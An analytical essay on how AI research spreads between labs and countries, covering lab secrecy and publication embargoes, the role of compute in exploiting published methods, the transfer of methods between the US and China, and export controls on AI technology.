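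DeepMind tightened its publishing rules at the risk of annoying the researchers it wanted to keep, which also suggests that labs consider the details valuable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lab can't see what its rivals already know and may be guarding something they found months ago. A company also has little reason to publish even if secrecy achieves nothing. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that a drug company can patent a discovery it publishes, whereas an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta, nobody has paid Google for them.

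The opposite view is that a rival needs to know only which direction works. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI disclosed little more than the approach, yet DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published nearly the same recipe within 130 days of its release. Labs did not adopt mixture-of-experts quickly, even though they had complete information about it.

But reasoning was unusually easy for other labs to reproduce. The method turned out to be simple, researchers had already published most of its parts, and a lab could try it on a model it already had. A method that works only with a new dataset and a full pre-training run would take much longer to reconstruct.

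On this evidence, secrecy probably delays the spread of technical details more than that of general research directions, at least for new capabilities that users can see. A company has to show customers what its product can do, which also shows rivals what is possible. OpenAI did not publish the problems, rewards and settings it used to train o1, but DeepSeek and Moonshot could find their own by experiment.

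The distinction doesn't hold for methods that only make training cheaper. If a lab finds a better optimiser, rivals see a slightly better or cheaper model, which could have many other causes, so the direction stays as hidden as the details. Outsiders still don't know which leading American labs use the optimiser Muon, even though the method is public.

Keeping quiet about a result may also protect a lead better than announcing it without explaining the method. If Q* was an early version of o1's method, OpenAI had no imitators for almost ten months after the first reports of Q*, whereas DeepSeek followed within ten weeks of o1's announcement.

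DeepMind's six-month embargo probably does the most harm to the groups that threaten Google least. Suppose Google releases a product built with a new method and publishes the paper six months later. Compared with immediate publication, a well-funded rival that can reconstruct the method in three months loses three months, while a university group that cannot afford the experiments loses all six.

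### The safety argument for secrecy

Some people want labs to publish less whether or not it helps the labs' business. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, praises DeepMind for avoiding hype. The writer suspects that DeepMind has also kept research private. The writer expects that a race to build AI more capable than humans would kill everyone, and would rather capability research happened in places that don't feed that race.

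The strength of this argument depends on how long secrets last. A delay of several years would give governments and safety researchers time to prepare, but three months would give them very little, and they would know less about the systems in the meantime. Secret research can also speed up a race inside the companies that do it. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has said that both open and secret research could hasten models that cause serious social and safety problems.

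A lab can publish evidence of danger while keeping its training methods secret. Anthropic's stated policy of publishing safety research and withholding capability findings is meant to do this. But the two kinds of research are not always easy to separate. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and the method also helped turn language models into successful products. A lab that applied the policy strictly would have had good grounds to withhold the method.

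### What secrecy costs

Reduced publishing hurts outside scrutiny first. An article quoted on downes.ca reports complaints in March 2023 that OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 made it harder to develop safeguards. Researchers who don't know what data a model was trained on can't easily tell whether it solved a test problem or memorized the answer. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Undisclosed overlap also makes estimates of how far one lab is behind another less reliable, because they depend on those tests.

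Some of DeepMind's reported restrictions would reduce scrutiny without protecting any method. A paper showing that Gemini performs badly on a task may help a competitor's marketing, but it rarely explains how to build a better model. Much of what outside evaluators find doesn't explain that either. They can report that a model helps with cyberattacks without describing its training data, although an evaluator who works inside a lab will learn some of its secrets. Stan reports that one contract seen by Reuters lets evaluators publish even confidential details without the lab's consent. A lab that signs such a contract relies on the evaluator's judgement to protect its methods.

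Safety researchers lose time when labs do not share their findings. If two labs separately discover that a monitoring technique fails, the second has wasted its effort, and a third may rely on the technique because neither published the failure. It is unclear how much safety work stays unpublished for competitive reasons. Some probably goes unpublished just because writing papers takes time.

The loss to universities may later hurt the companies too. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that reduced openness had hampered academic work, and that the largest AI companies were building on ideas from Google and universities. The chief executive of the European start-up Iris.ai made a similar complaint about DeepMind in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Albergotti's own example is a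 simpler kind of computer processor that IBM conceived in 1975 and set aside because it had no commercial use for it. Researchers at Berkeley heard of the idea five years later and developed it with public money, and its descendants now run nearly every smartphone.

Dean was more relaxed in December 2025, when he said that academic research had no borders and that political competition was not affecting collaboration (Hemmadi, 2025, *AI sovereignty and talent wars won’t slow Google down, chief scientist says*). This is compatible with Albrecht's complaint, because researchers can collaborate across borders on many subjects while their employers keep work on the most valuable ones private.

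DeepMind's hiring position also worsened as it tightened its publication rules. Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff, suggests that the rules made DeepMind less attractive to research-minded people. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab but then had to build products for Google.

The timing alone does not show that the rules drove people away. DeepMind's staff also cited pay, morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Most of those who left went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which offer hardly any more freedom to publish research on their best models. The rules are a more plausible explanation for researchers who left to found their own companies, such as David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. If Zeki is right, though, the rules partly defeat their own purpose,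 because a researcher whose paper Google withholds for six months may then join a rival and bring the method, along with knowledge of what failed.

### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a list of methods that leading labs had found by a certain date, including those that never reached rivals. For each method, an investigator would need to know when the lab first had it working, when it announced a result, when it published the details, and when each rival first used it. If a rival still didn't know a method at the end of the study, the investigator would record that it had stayed secret from that rival at least until then. Otherwise, the average time a method stayed secret would be based only on cases where a rival had learned it.

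Labs would not publish such a list, but they might give it to a trusted outsider who reported only averages. Mansfield obtained confidential estimates of this kind from 100 American firms in the 1980s. AI companies have more to lose than those firms did, and asking rivals about a secret method could reveal it, so the study would have to wait until the methods were a few years old.

The effect of DeepMind's embargo is simpler to test, because most of the delayed papers should eventually come out. Google could compare when each paper was ready with when it was published, and rivals could check when their own code first used the same method. If rivals usually started using a method within weeks of its publication, the embargo worked. If they already had the method by then, the embargo mainly delayed everybody else.

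Researchers could also run a small-scale experiment in which they take an unpublished improvement and give some teams only the result, others the general approach and others the full recipe, with equal compute for all. The time each team took to reproduce the improvement would show how much each level of detail helps. The experiment would not show how much harder the same details are to work out for a model that costs a hundred million dollars to train.

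## Why do labs with less compute gain less from a public idea?

Even if the leading labs published everything, rivals with less compute would gain less, because using a published method takes compute. A lab has to test the method on its own models, train a full-sized model with it, and then run that model for customers.

### Experiments, final runs and customers

Experiments usually cost more than the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) worked out how three companies divided their spending on R&D compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI had disclosed their totals when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the FLOP it took, the price of renting a chip, and the share of the chip's top speed that the lab probably achieved.

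| Company | Period | Total R&D compute | Share for final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu AI | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

The last column covers spending on test runs of various sizes, basic research, the generation of training data and unreleased models. If a serious trial of a new method cost $5 million and all this money went to trials, OpenAI could have paid for about 900, Zhipu AI for 38 and MiniMax for 22.

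A follower should need fewer trials, since it can see what worked for others. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this idea, but Zhipu AI's share doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its Hailuo video models. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

A small lab can also use less compute per trial, but only up to a point. Schneider and colleagues describe a private meeting of Chinese researchers and investors in January 2025. One view there was that a lab with only 100 GPUs was unlikely to get meaningful results, because each attempt would take too long. Another was that a method that improves efficiency on 2,000 GPUs may not work well on 10,000, where stability matters more. A lab with 2,000 GPUs can't test whether a method works at that larger scale.

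The final training run sets a firmer limit, because even a perfect recipe only multiplies what a lab can get from the compute it already has. Serving users also competes with research for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve around a billion people, and the rest for research and training. Suppose a smaller lab has 50,000 chips and needs 25,000 for its customers. If it adopts a reasoning method that doubles the compute per answer, serving the same customers takes all 50,000, leaving none for research. For a lab with a million chips and the same number of customers, the share of chips used to serve them would rise only from 2.5% to 5%.

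Labs also use revenue from customers to buy more chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### How much of the lead comes from compute?

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute and test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

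ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The term δ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends only on who built the model, and ε is the remainder for each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which rises steadily with compute even as scores approach 100 per cent.

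The estimated β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. Models from the last nine months of the data scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than equally large ones from the first year. Multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, would produce the same gain, and this figure is the compute multiplier for shared progress.

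Compute mattered far more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to compute, and 88 per cent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 per cent and Llama 2 scored 30.2 per cent, a difference of 2.5 points in log-odds. Compute added 2.9 points, shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. The change in ε subtracted 1.3 points, because GPT-4.5 ranked lower in efficiency among OpenAI's models than Llama 2 did among Meta's.

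Away from the frontier, compute efficiency depended heavily on the developer and the particular model. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. Even within a firm, after adjusting for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Public ideas therefore greatly help small labs reach a level that the leaders passed some time ago.

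The data behind these results end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which every leading lab now sells. Adding ten reasoning models, including o1, made frontier progress depend less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The main results also come from a single benchmark. On a set of hard maths problems, shared progress accounted for a factor of 11 and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for maths.

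The study's compute figures for large closed models are a website's estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, looks much too high. Even with the lowest chip price and highest efficiency that Denain and Wu consider likely, such a run would have cost about $4.8 billion. They estimate that OpenAI spent only about $500 million on all its final runs of that period, including GPT-4.5. But the conclusion does not depend on the GPT-4.5 figure. If the model had a tenth of the stated compute and the rest of the equation stayed the same, compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the website's estimates and got a similar pattern.

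The equation also assumes that shared progress multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor, a weakness that matters for small labs. If a new method helps large training runs more than small ones, the equation counts the extra gain as an effect of compute.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether better methods help large training runs more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the improvements and the switch to the transformer made it 7.9 times as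 efficient, although multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7. A lab that adopts several published methods should therefore expect a smaller combined gain than their published multipliers suggest.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, at a range of sizes. In both cases the prediction error L fell with compute C according to the same kind of formula:

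L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

The 1.9 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. With 25 times the compute, a lab would cut the removable error by 19 per cent using LSTMs and by 26 per cent using transformers, so the switch to transformers made a compute advantage more valuable. The transformer's multiplier over the LSTM was about 77 at 2017 compute levels and, by extrapolation, about 350 at 2023 levels.

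Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent improvement in how labs divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any added compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, a lab would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The two approaches give almost the same result in small training runs, but the results diverge in large ones. At 2023 levels of compute, the correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

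At those levels, all the improvements had a combined multiplier of about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent ones accounted for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined multiplier might be only 20.

In a hypothetical case, one lab has 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its final run and its rival has 2 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 25 to 1. Both adopt a published method that makes compute three times as effective at every scale. They can now match what 1.5 × 10²⁷ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have achieved before, so the ratio is still 25 to 1.

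Now suppose the multiplier grows with a lab's compute C in proportion to C^0.15. If it is 3 for the smaller lab, it is 3 × 25^0.15, or about 4.9, for the larger one. Matching their runs with the old method would then take 6 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the gap has widened to about 40 to 1. Both labs have better models, but the smaller lab is further behind.

The effect is modest when measured in time. Suppose compute for frontier training runs grows fourfold a year and better methods add a factor of three, so that results improve as if compute grew twelvefold. It then takes about 16 months to cross a gap of 25 to 1 and about 18 months to cross a gap of 40 to 1.

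The evidence that gains depend strongly on scale is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 are for compute budgets at least tens of thousands of times larger than those used in the experiments. When the team changed the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25 per cent, the total multiplier ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. They also warn that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better.

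It is also unclear whether the next public idea will favour large labs. Both of the scale-dependent improvements were public by 2022. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including rotary embedding, helped small and large models about equally. Some methods favour smaller budgets, as mixture-of-experts did in Meta's 2021 experiments. Mertens and colleagues found that the effect of compute did not change significantly over time. It might have changed if newer methods had strongly favoured large runs.

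When a method's benefit depends on scale, a small lab may not recognise this. The 2020 advice on model size looked nearly right in the small runs it was based on. A lab that can run only small experiments could reject a method that would have helped in a large run, or adopt one that stops helping as models grow.

### How much compute does it take to invent a method?

Inventing a method can take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total compute and hardware used for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the larger budget in the example above. A quarter of the innovations took hardly any computation, but some of these still needed many chips because they concern how to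 divide work among chips. The experiments for ZeRO, a way to spread the data structures used in training a model across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 Nvidia H100s.

Barnett also found that about half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a similar share needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of new methods in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips for such research.

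Inventing a method probably takes more compute than Barnett's figures suggest. He counted only published, successful experiments, and many papers did not include the later tests that showed the method worked in large models. He also left out post-training and everything closed labs have kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with a strict limit would have used their compute more carefully. The compute needed per innovation is also growing about 2.5 times a year. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and hardware limits would start to matter more.

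Gundlach and colleagues reach a different conclusion about hardware limits because they ask how much a lab gains from a method that already exists. If most of the gain appears only in large training runs, a shortage of chips slows progress even when researchers have plenty of ideas. Both conclusions can be right, since a lab in Beijing may be able to invent a method as important as the transformer on a few dozen chips and still need thousands to get most of the benefit.

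The research group Forethought argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that limits on algorithmic progress would probably be ineffective without limits on compute. A lab with growing compute would keep gaining more from the scale-dependent methods it already had.

### Does scarcity make a lab more efficient?

Copying cannot close a compute gap if everyone does it. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold when both sides benefit equally from the same trick. Rich labs also pick up outside ideas by reading academic papers, studying open-weight models, and hiring researchers from universities and smaller companies. For example, Meta's SWE-RL project used DeepSeek's GRPO within weeks of R1's release.

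Epoch AI also doubts that spillovers between companies are large enough to replace compute. It cites an economic study in which a 10 per cent rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 per cent. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor measure of a model's ability, but an effect of that size would hardly make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

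Some participants at the meeting in January 2025 argued that scarcity helps smaller labs by making them inventive. A lab with few chips has to find savings, and it may try unusual designs that a richer lab would avoid because a failed run would cost the richer lab far more. These participants thought American companies used GPUs extravagantly and that large companies cared most about finishing a model quickly.

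DeepSeek is the best example. Participants believed that it had about 10,000 older A100 chips and perhaps 3,000 H800s, and they dismissed an American executive's claim of 50,000 chips. Its best-known methods (multi-head latent attention, small experts and GRPO) all save memory or compute. But the shortage of chips also forced DeepSeek to give up other work, such as models that handle images. One participant thought that the company might do even better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips.

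In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with a factor of two coming from model design and training and another factor of two from data. He said this before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, so the gap may have changed since.

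The regression results from Mertens and colleagues are mixed. Across all models, DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and the difference could be due to chance. Among the larger models of the major developers, the coefficients imply that DeepSeek was about seven times as efficient as Meta, level with Google and about a quarter as efficient as OpenAI. But the study calculates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, this is correct only if the parameter count includes just the parameters used per token. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would overstate its compute 18-fold.

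Even if a shortage of chips clearly helped DeepSeek, that would be weak evidence that scarcity helps in general. People study DeepSeek because it succeeded, and many other labs with few chips have invented nothing notable. By contrast, large language models based on the transformer, the rules for scaling them up and the first reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Barnett's figures suggest that smaller labs had the resources to do some of this work, so Google and OpenAI may have succeeded as much because of their researchers as because of their chips.

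DeepSeek published the methods behind its real savings, so other labs could use them too. If a lab with few chips finds a way to halve the compute needed to train a model, and a lab with 25 times as many chips adopts it, both can train better models, but the larger lab still has 25 times the compute. The smaller lab's advantage from the method lasts only until the larger one copies it.

### The American and Chinese compute gap

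The largest American labs have been adding chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The table gives the capacity each lab used at that point, expressed as an equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Lab | Millions of H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
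| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

There are no equally detailed estimates for Chinese labs, but there are some for China as a whole. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that this share has fallen over time. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent by Epoch AI's count.

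The 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented chips make up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. Counting both raises the Chinese share to about 9 per cent, if the two estimates cover the same chips.

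The measured lag of Chinese models is shorter than the gap in compute would suggest. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated the actual lead at 6.5 months and attributed the difference to distillation. This account is second-hand, and better use of compute could also explain part of the difference.

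Earlier in 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap might be widening. But when Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Tang runs a listed company that needs more chips and investors' confidence. His first statement may have helped the company seek chips, and his second may have reassured investors.

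Since then, chips have become harder for Chinese labs to get. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the American government announced in November 2026 that data centres would need a licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Chinese companies have also warned that they may cut their expansion plans.

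Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and will get the best Chinese ones first. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, which published or first adopted many of the Chinese methods in this history, are in a weaker position. They make no profit and must keep releasing new models to raise money.

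## Do ideas also flow out of China, and can governments stop the flow?

American developers now use several methods from DeepSeek and other Chinese labs and credit them in their technical reports. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of the country's strongest models. The United States has mostly restricted chips instead.

### Latent attention and sparse attention

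DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in May 2024 to shrink the memory a model needs for the text it is working on. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads running in parallel, and it stores their keys and values for all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads per layer, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Latent attention compresses these into 512 numbers shared by all the heads and adds 64 for the token's position, for a total of 576. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the 61 layers then need about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. Most rivals already saved memory by letting groups of heads share keys and values. With eight groups, they would store 2,048 numbers per token in every layer, about 3.6 times as many as latent attention.

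DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company added in September 2025, reduces the amount of calculation. A small extra network called the indexer gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ), summed over the indexer's heads

Here qⱼ is a short query for the current token, kₛ is a short key for the earlier one, and wⱼ is the weight of head j. The model then runs its main attention only on the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6 per cent of them. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but with far fewer numbers and at lower precision. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the weights of full attention, then trained the whole model to work with the selected tokens. The company cut its prices by more than half when it released the first model with this method.

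### Chinese methods in American models

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano, an open mixture-of-experts model, in December 2025. In its report on the model, Nvidia credits DeepSeek's work for the small experts and for the adjustable bonus that spreads tokens among them. DeepSeek had built both on a design that Google published in 2017, so the idea went from an American company to a Chinese one and back in under nine years. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trained Olmo 3 with a version of GRPO that includes several changes ByteDance and Tsinghua University had made. OpenAI lists rotary position embedding, the method from Su Jianlin's blog, in its description of its gpt-oss models.

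Latent and sparse attention are harder to find in American models. The Chinese labs Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI have adopted them, with latent attention in Moonshot's Kimi K2 and both methods in Zhipu's GLM-5, but OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 4 let groups of heads share keys and values instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose what kind of attention their best closed models use, so any of them could be using DeepSeek's methods.

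Patents offer a broader but older measure. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise AI patents and studied citations between American and Chinese ones. Chinese inventors relied more on recent American work than Americans did on Chinese work, and Americans cited Chinese patents more intensively outside the core areas of AI. The data end in 2023, before DeepSeek published any of the methods above, and AI labs often do not patent their training methods.

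### Who uses Chinese models?

Using a Chinese model is different from using a Chinese method. The American start-up Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 by further training an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It could do this without knowing how Zhipu had trained the original.

The most detailed study of who uses these models is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026). They combined policy documents, a list of open models, research papers, American patents and records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On GitHub they counted forks, which are copies of a project that programmers make to use or change it. They compared the weeks before and after four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024, three of which were export controls. Forks of language-model projects rose by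 0.143 per project per week among developers they classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those classed as American.

This result is doubtful because of how they classified developers. They counted any fork made before 6 p.m. as Chinese and any later one as American. GitHub records times in Universal Time, so if they used those times unchanged, the forks they counted as Chinese include any made during Europe's working day or the morning in New York. They used the same rule to find that developers in both countries adopted new models at similar rates at first, but that adoption kept growing for longer in China.

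Jin and colleagues have better evidence from research papers, because it uses the authors' institutions. They searched titles and abstracts for five model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that Chinese and American researchers mentioned the Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Company researchers in both countries mentioned models from both, with a modest preference for their own country's. Researchers may mention a model because they built on it or only because they tested it, so these counts are weak evidence of whether American labs train models the way Chinese labs do.

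American patents hardly mention Chinese models. Jin and colleagues think lawyers and compliance rules discourage companies from naming them. Publication delays may also be part of the reason, since the American patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. An application that mentioned DeepSeek-R1 in the week of its release would have appeared in July 2026.

The study also suggests that American chip controls pushed Chinese researchers towards methods that save compute. After October 2022, China's output of papers on these methods grew faster than America's. But the study measures this by the difference between the two countries' paper counts, which would also grow if Chinese researchers wrote more papers on every topic.

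### China's draft controls

China's government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

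The bans cover tools that write malicious software for attacks on critical systems, and models trained on what Chinese law calls core data. For other large models, companies would need a licence to export the weights, important versions saved during training, the source code, the design of the network, and methods for making training or use more efficient. The requirement applies if a model meets any one of three conditions:

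- Training it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The first condition does not yet affect any released Chinese model. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The second condition already applies to Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Mixture-of-experts models meet the second condition well before the first, because training compute depends only on the parameters a model uses per token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B uses 95 billion, so training takes about 6 × 95 billion = 5.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

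A lab could avoid the size limit by building a slightly smaller model. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.4 in November with 750 billion parameters and claims it performs like a model with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The third condition could still bring such a model under the rule, but ChinaTalk notes that the draft does not name a ranking body and that existing rankings often disagree.

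The draft also covers know-how that papers usually leave out. It includes methods for connecting clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, dividing work among them and keeping them running when parts fail, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

China's proposed controls exempt anything already public through open-source release or academic papers, so they would not cover latent attention, GRPO or the weights of Kimi K3. The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases, which would let companies proceed as soon as they register, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models over the internet because the draft treats that as a service, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

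### What has happened since October?

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they sell any of the listed technologies abroad, license them for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of them. The rule also covers exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of the ministries requiring registration for technologies only proposed for the catalogue. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign owners with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed.

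Registration has not stopped open releases. According to an account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released models openly and licensed them for use abroad by 22 October (cited in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). State media chose to announce these two successes, so they do not show how many other companies are waiting.

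In November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. The draft may have contributed to both decisions. But Alibaba had already withheld the weights of earlier flagship models, and Zhipu AI had carried out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft.

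The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue change as a draft, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) called it a proposal on 3 December. For now, companies must register but do not need the new licences.

### Why American rules leave published research alone

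American export rules do not cover information that anyone can obtain freely. Nor do they cover the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists intend to publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. In 1982 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that open scientific communication accounted for only a small part of the American technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. In 1985 President Reagan made it national policy to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If a project needed secrecy for national security, the government was to classify it.

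Requiring a licence to publish would also be hard to defend under the American constitution. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. To stop a lab from publishing a training method, the government would probably have to justify restricting speech.

These exclusions do not cover a method that a lab keeps secret. But the American control list has no general entry for AI training methods, so a company can usually explain such a method to a foreign partner without a licence, unless the rules restrict that partner or the intended use. Adding training methods to the list would affect hiring as well as trade, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Labs might then need licences for many of their own researchers.

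### Weights, access and laboratory security

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the same number that appears in China's draft. It did not cover open-weight models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The department formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, just over a month after China proposed its own, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

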